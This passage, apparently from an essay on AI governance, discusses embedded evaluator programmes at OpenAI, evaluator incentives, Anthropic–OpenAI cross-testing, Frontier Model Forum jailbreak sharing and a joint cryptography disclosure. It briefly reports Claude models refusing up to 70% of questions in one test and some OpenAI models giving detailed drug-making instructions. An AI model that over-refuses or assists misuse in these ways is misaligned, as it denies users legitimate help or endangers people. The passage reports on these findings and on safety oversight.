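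The new terms were much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies had promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, and hopes the pilot is a step towards it. If OpenAI never goes further, it will have dropped a pledge without having to announce it.

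Two of the other organizations made their terms public. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what Transluce would assess, what it expected to publish and its staff's working conditions. An evaluator that states its limits in advance can't later mislead people by keeping quiet about them.

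Evaluators still want the company to invite them back. Suppose an evaluator thinks that another year inside a company is worth 10 points to public safety, and that a harsh report would cut its chance of returning from 80% to 40%. The harsh report would lower the expected value of future access by 4 points, so the evaluator has a reason to soften any criticism it values at less than that. This pressure comes from the evaluator's concern for safety, so forbidding it to own shares doesn't help.

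A guaranteed term helps because the company can't end an evaluator's access over an unfavorable report. It also helps if a second evaluator will examine the same systems later, since it may find what the first left out. The period before publication also needs a fixed end date, because a company that can always ask for more time to fix a problem can in practice veto publication.

### Agreements between rival companies

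In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their results at the same time. The simultaneous release solved Hobbes's problem of who goes first, since neither company had to publish its own weaknesses and then wait for the other to do the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published unflattering findings from tests of each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests for false statements, but were slightly better than its own o3 model at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found some OpenAI models more willing to help with misuse, including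 by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better.

The promise was fairly easy to keep because the models were already public and OpenAI had launched a newer one, GPT-5, before the results came out. The cooperation didn't remove other sources of conflict. According to a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Companies that want to repeat the exercise should agree beforehand on how access will end.

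The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was meant to last longer. In March 2025, all the Forum's member companies signed it, agreeing to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The sharing was voluntary and restricted to members.

In February 2026 the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, but it didn't say how much each company had shared. A company doesn't break a voluntary agreement by keeping a discovery to itself, and outsiders can't tell when it does. Members have a good reason to pass on a jailbreak that might also work on their own models, but less reason to report a new dangerous ability, which would show rivals how far ahead they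 are. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, which would reveal little about any one company but would show whether members were reporting dangerous abilities.

Competition law limits what rivals can promise one another. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. OpenAI's head of global affairs said that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first. A Senate proposal would exempt only the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new abilities would need special protection. So the companies have the least legal certainty about the agreements that would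 do most to slow a race.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). A regulator that could inspect the agreements would help, since it could check that the companies were delaying dangerous products and not merely avoiding competition.

### The joint statement on cryptography

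On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

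The companies faced the same choice as Alder, with more at stake. Either company could have announced its discovery alone and taken the credit, but an early announcement might also have told attackers where to look. The matter stayed secret for months, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong. Axios also reported that the government had asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The National Security Agency published its warning on 2 December, sooner than even the companies expected. A breach would have angered the government as well as a rival, so the companies' restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat an agreement that only the two of them knew about.

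The statement endorses the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, though it doesn't mention a pause. When two companies sign such a statement together, it becomes harder for either to change its mind. If one later decided that a pause was wise, saying so would mean contradicting its partner as well as itself, and it might say nothing instead. Readers also can't tell from a joint statement which company holds a view firmly and which only accepted the wording.

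Groups can avoid most of this by making promises about what they will do while leaving each other free to say what they believe. Alder and Birch can agree on when to publish, who checks the data and how much notice each must give. They shouldn't agree to defend the finding whatever happens. If Birch repeats the experiment in May and gets a different result, either group should be able to take its name off the paper and publicly explain why, without the other's permission.
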